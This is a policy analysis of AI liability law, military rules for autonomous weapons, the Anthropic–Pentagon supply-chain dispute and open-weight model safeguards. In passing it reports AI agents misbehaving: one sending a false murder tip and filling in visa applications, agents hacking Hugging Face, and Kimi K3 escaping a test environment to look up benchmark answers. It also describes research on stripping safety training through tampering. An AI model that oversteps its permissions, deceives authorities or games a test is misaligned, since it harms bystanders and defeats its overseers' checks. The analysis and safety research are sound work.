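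Lanphear, whose firm defends companies in such cases, thinks the bill is unlikely to pass as written. She objects that it treats safety rules unevenly. A system that broke an applicable rule would automatically count as defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed, while obeying the rule would only be evidence in the developer's favour. If a regulator required a proven alignment method, the bill would strongly encourage developers to adopt it, because a system without the method would automatically count as defective in any related case, though a developer that used the method could still lose.

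The bill would also apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Applying it to earlier harm would help victims but not improve safety, because a developer can't prevent harm a model has already caused by aligning it afterward.

Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed similar rules in a draft bill in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) explains that victims wouldn't have to identify a reasonable alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". In other cases, a proven alignment method would give them that alternative.

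Hawley's second bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower. It would make both developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when agents hack into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley had said beforehand that the bill would cover reckless design and reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer that had used a proven method would be hard to call reckless, but one that had refused a method accepted by informed outsiders would need a good explanation.

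Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes the liability test as whether a developer put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills. A company could meet this test by making its model worse at hacking, but that would not reduce any tendency the model had to deceive its users in other ways.

Lori Trahan, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers would then benefit from adopting a proven method only to the extent that it prevented accidents, but victims wouldn't have to find out whether the developer had applied it properly.

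### Bills for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, has drafted a bill for legislators to adopt, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would apply to general-purpose models that took more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers would be strictly liable if their model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least \$1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over any 12-month period. A developer couldn't argue that the model had acted unexpectedly or by itself, and couldn't make its customers pay the damages. Businesses that only used the model would be exempt.

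The bill fits the claim about catastrophic risk better than the others, but it would work best for medium-sized catastrophes. In the earlier example of a \$10 trillion disaster, the developer would still reject the \$3 billion method because the developer couldn't pay most of the damages. The institute's summary lists no compulsory insurance to cover the rest.

The thresholds would also exclude most near misses. If a rogue agent did \$50 million of damage without hurting anyone or disrupting critical infrastructure, victims would have to rely on existing law, even if the accident revealed a fault that could later kill thousands. Weil's proposal would instead make small accidents like this expensive for developers, since nobody could pay for the damage from a large one.

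A separate product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would cover smaller harms. Its factors for deciding whether a model is defective include human control mechanisms, so a proven alignment method should count in a developer's favour. The bill would also cancel contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. In the warehouse example, the developer could no longer recover \$2 million from the application provider and would pay the full \$10.3 million.

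An Illinois bill, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, takes almost the opposite approach to the institute's catastrophe bill. Wright (2026) explains in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that it would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Developers would be protected only if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could meet those conditions without using the best alignment method available, and would then have no reason to fear lawsuits over the most serious accidents.

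### The dispute over an exemption

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration presented liability as an alternative to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired the president's science council, also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

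Bessent also said that the leading developers were asking for an exemption from liability, and urged Congress to refuse. A week later, he told CNBC that the companies wanted to warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world and have the government protect them from the consequences (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He added that they could slow down whenever they liked.

The public record supports only part of this accusation. Days before Bessent spoke, Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". It would protect companies from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they could discuss safety standards. It wouldn't stop an injured person from suing Anthropic. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI didn't think it needed such a waiver.

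OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill is much closer to what Bessent described. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026) mentions both requests but identifies no developer that asked Congress for a general exemption. Bessent seems to have conflated one company's antitrust request with another's support for a state bill. The antitrust waiver also drew reasonable objections. Sacks compared the companies' demands to blackmail, and a former federal trade commissioner thought they amounted to a call for a cartel.

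Before Bessent testified, the administration had issued an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the order didn't address product liability, which left it unclear whether the administration would support the AI LEAD Act. Since most tort law comes from the states, a broad challenge to state AI laws could weaken the lawsuits that Bessent was counting on.

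The White House soon asked for more than lawsuits, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Kahn reports that the company told the governments involved only months after the incidents, apparently because it hadn't discovered them until it went back through its logs. On October 9 a new White House group, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It threatened unspecified consequences for those that didn't.

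In November the group softened its position and urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that reported critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This trade is sensible if victims can still sue, but proposing it means accepting Ramakrishnan's point that liability discourages companies from investigating their own systems.

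The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that liability doesn't replace regulation. A regulator that knew of a proven alignment method could stop a developer from releasing a model without it, while a court normally can't act until someone has been harmed. Liability is still useful for dangers that no rule covers.

Amodei also concentrated on regulation in his November essay, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. None of them would change liability law. In October his company was already lobbying for a bill that would let the government block a model if it risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or \$1 billion of damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*.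 Under the bill, independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would examine its models. If they learned to recognise a proven method, they could report its absence before anyone was hurt.

### Causation and intent

Even under the strictest bill, a victim has to show that the AI caused the harm. The Raines must persuade a jury that their son would have lived if GPT-4o had behaved differently. People harmed by AI agents also have to find out that an AI was involved. The Philadelphia police treated Anthropic's false tip as spam and might never have learned where it came from if Anthropic hadn't told them.

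Suppose an alignment method costs \$300 million a year and cuts the annual harm a developer does to outsiders from \$500 million to \$100 million. If victims win every case under strict liability, the method saves the developer \$400 million a year in damages, so the developer adopts it. If victims can prove causation for only 70% of the harm, the saving falls to \$280 million, which is less than the method costs, and the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

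A negligence rule could give the developer a stronger incentive to adopt the method. If courts accepted the method as reasonable care, a developer that adopted it would avoid liability for the entire \$350 million that victims could prove. But victims would also have to show that a developer had skipped the method or applied it badly. If this extra burden reduced their success rate below 60%, the developer would again refuse to adopt it. The European presumptions could therefore increase adoption more than a change from negligence to strict liability would.

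Having to prove intent is an obstacle mostly in criminal law. The main American hacking law applies to people who break into computers intentionally, and it is hard to say whose intent counts when an AI agent does it unprompted. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible, but a prosecutor would have had to prove what someone there intended. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told the Senate that hacking and similar laws may fail for this reason, and recommended strict liability for developers. He also thought consumer protection law and ordinary tort law could already support some claims.

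Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This could happen if the user had given an innocent instruction and the developer had taken reasonable care. The agent has no money and isn't a legal person. AB 316 wouldn't help, since it removes one defence without making a careful company liable. A proven alignment method would make such accidents rarer. But under a negligence rule, a larger share of the remaining victims would go without compensation, because more developers would have been careful.

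### Shared responsibility, delay and foreign developers

A model's behaviour depends on the developer that trained it, the business that adapted it and the user who gave the instruction. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a research group, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. If a court divided the damages as the Tesla jury did, the developer in the example above would pay a third. The method would then save the developer at most \$133 million, less than half the method's cost.

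One remedy is joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any of the responsible parties. Victims would usually choose the developer, which is often the richest of them. Under the AI LEAD Act, a business that deployed the AI could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the developer was bankrupt or out of reach, the business could have to pay the victim. This would give businesses a reason to avoid developers that a large judgment could bankrupt.

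Kahn warns that holding AI developers strictly liable for what their customers do might push developers into their customers' lines of business. A developer that will be liable for a medical chatbot anyway may prefer to run its own so that it can control how people use the model. This could improve safety, but it would leave fewer independent companies buying models and demanding that they be safe.

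Lawsuits also take years. The Tesla verdict came six years after the crash. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a \$1 billion judgment six years away as a cost of about \$564 million today. A struggling start-up that doesn't expect to exist by then may discount it much more. Compulsory insurance would make companies pay part of the cost earlier, through premiums.

Foreign developers are even harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act would require them to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there, and the attorney general could ask a court to block those that didn't. The European directive lets victims claim from an importer or representative inside the EU if the manufacturer is outside it. Both measures give a victim somebody to sue, but an American who wins a judgment against a Chinese company must still find assets to seize,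 because the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. A developer that needs American customers would probably pay the judgment to keep them, but one with no business or property in the United States could ignore the court.

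## Military and intelligence programs

Armed forces and spy agencies can often ignore lawsuits even in their own country. They don't depend on customers or insurers either, so they would use a proven alignment method only if commanders wanted it or a political leader ordered it.

### Immunity, contractors and secrecy

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government without its consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees. But they can't sue over harm abroad, combat activities in wartime, or official decisions that involve policy judgment. Choosing a faster AI system over a safer one could count as such a decision. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court also barred claims by service members injured on duty.

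The Federal Tort Claims Act prevents most of Weil's proposal from applying to the government's own AI systems. It forbids punitive damages, and in 1972 the Supreme Court held, in a case about sonic booms from military aircraft, that it doesn't allow strict liability. The government also insures itself, paying for losses out of public money as they arise, so no insurer investigates what went wrong. Most court awards come from a central Treasury fund, so the agency that caused the harm usually loses nothing from its own budget.

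Companies that build military equipment have a separate protection, the government contractor defence. In 1983 David Boyle, a Marine pilot, drowned after his helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger it knew about and the government didn't.

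The duty to warn would give an AI developer a reason to tell the Pentagon about the risks of a system without a proven alignment method. If the Pentagon approved the system anyway, people it harmed might have nobody to sue. The defence is weaker for standard products. The Court gave the example of an official who orders a stock helicopter by its model number and has no particular interest in how the hatch opens. A developer that sold the Pentagon the same model it sold to banks might therefore remain liable.

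Secrecy can defeat a claim that the law otherwise allows. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 and killed several civilian engineers, their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to release it, saying it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted that argument in 1953. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. People harmed by a classified AI system might not even learn that an AI was involved.

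Suing a foreign government is even harder. Missouri won a judgment of about \$24 billion against China in March 2025 for hoarding medical supplies during the covid pandemic, after courts dismissed its other claims. China took no part in the case and rejected the judgment.

### Why a commander would want obedient machines

The best argument for adoption is that a weapon that doesn't do what its operators intend endangers their own side. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The army didn't need a lawsuit to care about such failures. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

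Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, raised the same concern with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June 2026. According to his office, Gallego asked how new rules would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and whether enemies might deliberately cause such accidents to get allies to withdraw permission for American bases.

Armed forces also have advantages as buyers. They can test a model on secret tasks and hire the few people able to judge the evidence. They care less about price than businesses do. One order from the leadership can apply to every unit, whereas customers adopt a commercial standard one at a time.

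However, military and intelligence programs care a great deal about speed. Suppose a drone force flies 1,000 missions. Without an alignment method, the drones hit 600 enemy targets and attack their own side six times. With the method, they attack their own side once, but extra checks reduce the enemy targets hit to 560. A commander would adopt the method only if they considered one attack on friendly troops at least as bad as missing eight enemy targets. Most commanders would probably accept that trade in peacetime, but an army losing a war might not.

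Harm to civilians and other countries counts in this calculation only if the commander gives it weight. The NotPetya attack of 2017 suggests that a commander may give it little. Western governments blamed the attack on Russian military intelligence, which had apparently aimed it at Ukraine. The malware spread around the world, did an estimated \$10 billion of damage and reached Rosneft, Russia's own state oil company. Its makers faced no insurance premium or enforceable court award, and the risk to Russian companies hadn't stopped them. A state racing a rival would also be under pressure to cut precautions, as Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

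### American rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".

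The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires testing and a way for people to intervene if a weapon starts to act in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from its operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The weapon must also be tested again after any change to the way it operates, including changes caused by machine learning.

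The retesting rule would suit a proven alignment method, since further training can undo the method's effects. The directive specifies results, not techniques, so officials could accept the method as evidence of control without rewriting much of it. But the directive covers weapons and expressly excludes cyber operations, so it would not apply to an agent like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, even if a military hacking unit used that agent.

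Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through this review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and the expected duration, according to AGORA.

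Policy has since moved towards speed. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to "speed of adoption first". The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Gallego (2026) worried that the update would compress testing or limit commanders' discretion over the use of force. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth proposed in October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance issued two months later to speed up the work.

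The administration cares about control as well as speed. According to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft, NSPM-11 requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", with rigorous testing throughout, and forbids suppliers to disable or modify a system in use without federal approval. A proven alignment method would help to meet the first requirement. The second concerns who controls the system, an issue the Pentagon had just fought over with a supplier.

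### Refusing orders

A developer and its users may disagree about what an aligned system should do. A general who wants drones that never attack the wrong target may not want them to refuse to attack the target they are assigned. The same technique might produce drones that refuse or drones that don't, depending on who chooses the goals. A state could therefore adopt the method eagerly and remove every refusal the developer had built in.

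People who refuse orders have sometimes stopped disasters. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed. Soldiers in many countries have a legal duty to disobey plainly criminal orders. Making machines obedient would solve the technical problem of controlling AI, but replacing soldiers with those machines would remove an obstacle to a dictator.

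But refusals also have drawbacks for a legitimate government. A model that unexpectedly refuses to continue during an operation could get people killed, and no elected official chose the limits that a company trained into it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to \$200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

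Anthropic gave different reasons for the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. It argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law hadn't anticipated. A proven alignment method might have settled the disagreement over warfare, but it would have made the one over surveillance worse, because a more reliable model would also be better at surveillance.

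In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

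Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | To exclude a supplier that rejected an essential contract term |

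*The two rulings on Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.*

Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon is running a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before they use it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. A week later the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted a senior official saying the company was still designated a supply chain risk. A separate designation under another law remained in force.

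In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's behaviour. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users, and the majority thought this gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would perform as needed. Lin had examined one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version and Claude refused some requests. She found no sign that the agency considered the refusals malicious or even careless, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix them.

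Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology the military depends on. That is a good reason to buy from somebody else, but a much weaker reason to forbid defence contractors from doing any business with the supplier, as Hegseth had announced in February.

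On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

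However the case ends, it is the clearest example so far of a very large customer trying to change how an AI developer limits its product, and the customer wanted fewer limits. Anthropic told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. NSPM-11 then directed agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" contrary to administration policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Developers that want government business now have a strong reason to sell models that do anything lawful the government asks.

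Officials still wanted Anthropic's best technology. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model within weeks of the designation, according to news reports in the California court's record. If the safest model were also the most capable, an intelligence agency might get a proven alignment method without asking for it.

### China's military

China has published no policy on autonomous weapons as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so outsiders rely on diplomatic papers, purchasing notices and articles by military researchers. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

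China's other statements leave it a lot of freedom. In 2018 it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them as weapons that nobody can stop once started and that can learn to exceed human expectations. Almost any weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition. In February 2026 China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI that 35 other countries supported.

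Chinese officers have the same practical reasons as American ones to want AI they can control. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found military experts worried about whether AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat. China's army also answers to the Communist Party, not the state, and the party has removed many senior officers in recent years. Party leaders would have an obvious use for machines that reliably follow their orders. These are reasons to want obedient models, and nothing in the public record suggests that Chinese commanders want models that refuse harmful orders.

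Open-weight models let an army use AI without negotiating with its developer. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence and supporting decisions. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban. In October 2025 Reuters described about a dozen purchasing notices from that year in which Chinese military bodies mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also reported that the state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself in support of combat troops.

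These reports are evidence of interest and experiments, not of what soldiers use in the field. They also show how an army could acquire an alignment method without asking for it, by downloading a model that already includes it. The army's engineers could then remove whatever they disliked, though they would probably try to keep the parts that made the model follow instructions.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

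Governments have faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. A permissive action link is a lock built into a weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

The locks were first adopted to secure the nuclear weapons that the United States kept in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. Late in 1960 the physicist Harold Agnew toured bases there with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He was alarmed to find a single young American with a rifle guarding allied planes that carried American bombs. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory were already working on a lock. The committee pressed the new president, John F. Kennedy, to adopt it, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, supported it. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO forces.

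Many officers disliked Kennedy's 1962 order to put coded locks on nuclear weapons. They feared that a lock would break or the code wouldn't arrive in time, leaving them unable to fire when ordered. These fears were reasonable, since an enemy might destroy the headquarters that held the codes. In 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some short-range nuclear weapons still had no such locks. The Navy resisted longest, because messages may not reach a submarine and firing its missiles already took several people. A 1994 government review finally called for coded controls on every American nuclear system, including submarines, by 1997.

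Nuclear weapon locks were cheap, addressed an obvious danger and had a president's support, yet they took about as long to come into general use as double hulls did. An alignment method might spread faster, because a lock can only stop a weapon from working, while better control of an AI system could make it more useful in battle. But the locks were easier to check, because an inspector could enter the wrong code and confirm that the weapon stayed safe.

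The locks also protected only against disobedience. Anyone with the right code can open them, even to carry out a terrible order. This appealed to presidents, who gained control over their officers and allies without limiting their own choices.

The United States shared the lock technology selectively. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it. American experts secretly helped France with weapon safety from the 1970s. But the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request in the 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American weapon designs. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials considered giving locks to Pakistan but decided against it. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

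Access to coded locks did not always lead to their use. Britain, America's closest nuclear partner, left them off its air-dropped bombs. Crews armed these bombs with a simple cylindrical key until the weapons were retired in 1998. The Royal Navy had objected that locks would imply its officers might disobey orders.

A government that discovered a proven alignment method would find it harder to decide whether to share it. Publishing the method would make a rival's AI less likely to escape control, which would benefit everyone, but it could also give the rival better weapons. The rival, like Pakistan, might suspect a trap, though it would have less reason to if the method came from published research its own scientists could repeat.

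### What public documents can show

Directives, contracts and purchasing notices show what officials say they require, but rarely whether anyone complies. When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon in 2023 how it was carrying out the revised directive, officials wouldn't discuss reviews of particular weapons. The 2019 statement that no weapon had needed senior review could mean that none was autonomous enough, or that officials had waived the requirement. Reports of waivers go to congressional committees, which may keep them secret.

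Court cases reveal more, but only when somebody can sue. The public knows how the Pentagon tests Claude largely because Anthropic went to court. There would be no such record if a developer had accepted every demand, or if a government laboratory had built its own system. An agency could therefore already take alignment more seriously than any company does, or have removed every safeguard, without the public knowing.

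Nuclear history suggests that the uncertainty could last for decades. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would never delay a launch. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. By then the disputed events were about 40 years old, and the public still couldn't check who was right.

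## Open-weight models, hobbyists and criminals

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, including an army, needs nothing more from its developer. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, correct faults and withdraw the model, but it loses these powers over every copy that other people download. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days of releasing it, but it can't recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

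Users can also alter a downloaded model and weaken its safety training, deliberately or by accident. An alignment method that worked at release might no longer work in some copies a month later.

### Pressures that survive publication

A publisher still has a reputation to protect when it decides what to release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking material from the training data because it didn't want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). China's draft export controls on AI hacking tools were still open for comment, but Moonshot was already under pressure from Washington. Its previous model, K3, had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers.

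Moonshot gave up a modest part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking, but the released model is still far better at it than K3, the model it replaced. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws. A version that kept the hacking material solved 90.5%, and K3 had solved 33.3%.

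Other publishers seem to feel little pressure over safeguards. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models don't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

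Websites that host models can face pressure from their customers and suppliers. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-making models, banned models that imitate real people, partly because of pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 such models to Hugging Face. A platform can make a model harder to find, but it can't delete the copies its users have saved.

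Cloud providers have more control over how the largest models are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the trained numbers inside the model. Even at half a byte each, storing them would take about 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of 44 top consumer graphics cards. Most people who want to use Kimi will therefore rent it from Moonshot or a cloud provider, either of which can close the accounts of people it catches misusing the model.

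Business customers keep some influence too. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon sells its open-weight model, Ergo, through its cloud service and also lets customers download it. A bank could demand a proven alignment method from Amazon as it would from any other supplier. If Amazon complied, everyone who downloaded the same weights would get it too, including people who had never asked for it.

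### The gap behind closed models

Researchers usually measure the gap in time, by taking an open model's score and looking up when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of four months in May 2026 and a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar lag of four to seven months for two leading open models. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

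The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's answers can leak into the training data.

A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June 2026. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model in June scored 60.

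Kimi K3.1 Pro looked closer than that at its launch, when it scored 55 on the same company's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). Kimi's score had dropped to about 46 or 47, which suggests that the index had changed as well as the competition.

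Amazon (2026) published a comparison when it released Ergo on December 1. The comparison includes Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters that the French company Mistral released in October.

| Model | Weights | Public coding test | Amazon's private coding test | Amazon's private test of very long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 58.6 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 65.4 | 20.5 |
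| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 39.4 | 7.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 78.7 | 72.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 71.3 | 85.3 | 60.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 80.8 | 44.9 |

*Percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt, from Amazon's launch figures. The public test is DeepSWE.*

Kimi beat all three closed models on the public test, but the best closed model solved more than three times as many of the longest private tasks as the best open model. Amazon drew the private tasks from its own businesses, which may have favoured Ergo over other open models, but it had no obvious reason to favour competing closed models.

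Amazon's launch post led with speed, low cost and the control customers gain by running a model themselves. Moonshot AI said in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that Kimi matched or approached the strongest closed models, and emphasised coding, 3D design and financial research. Moonshot also charges half the price of Opus 5.5. Neither company led with alignment, which would make sense if they thought customers cared more about price and performance.

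### Safeguards that survive alteration

A determined effort can remove current safety training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences against tampering. Tampering could make every one comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. These models were far smaller than Kimi. Inventors of defences against tampering tend to report much stronger resistance than independent testers find.

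A more promising approach is to keep dangerous facts out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats before training several models. The models' other abilities didn't suffer, and the filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtering withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as earlier safeguards had. But the models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it.

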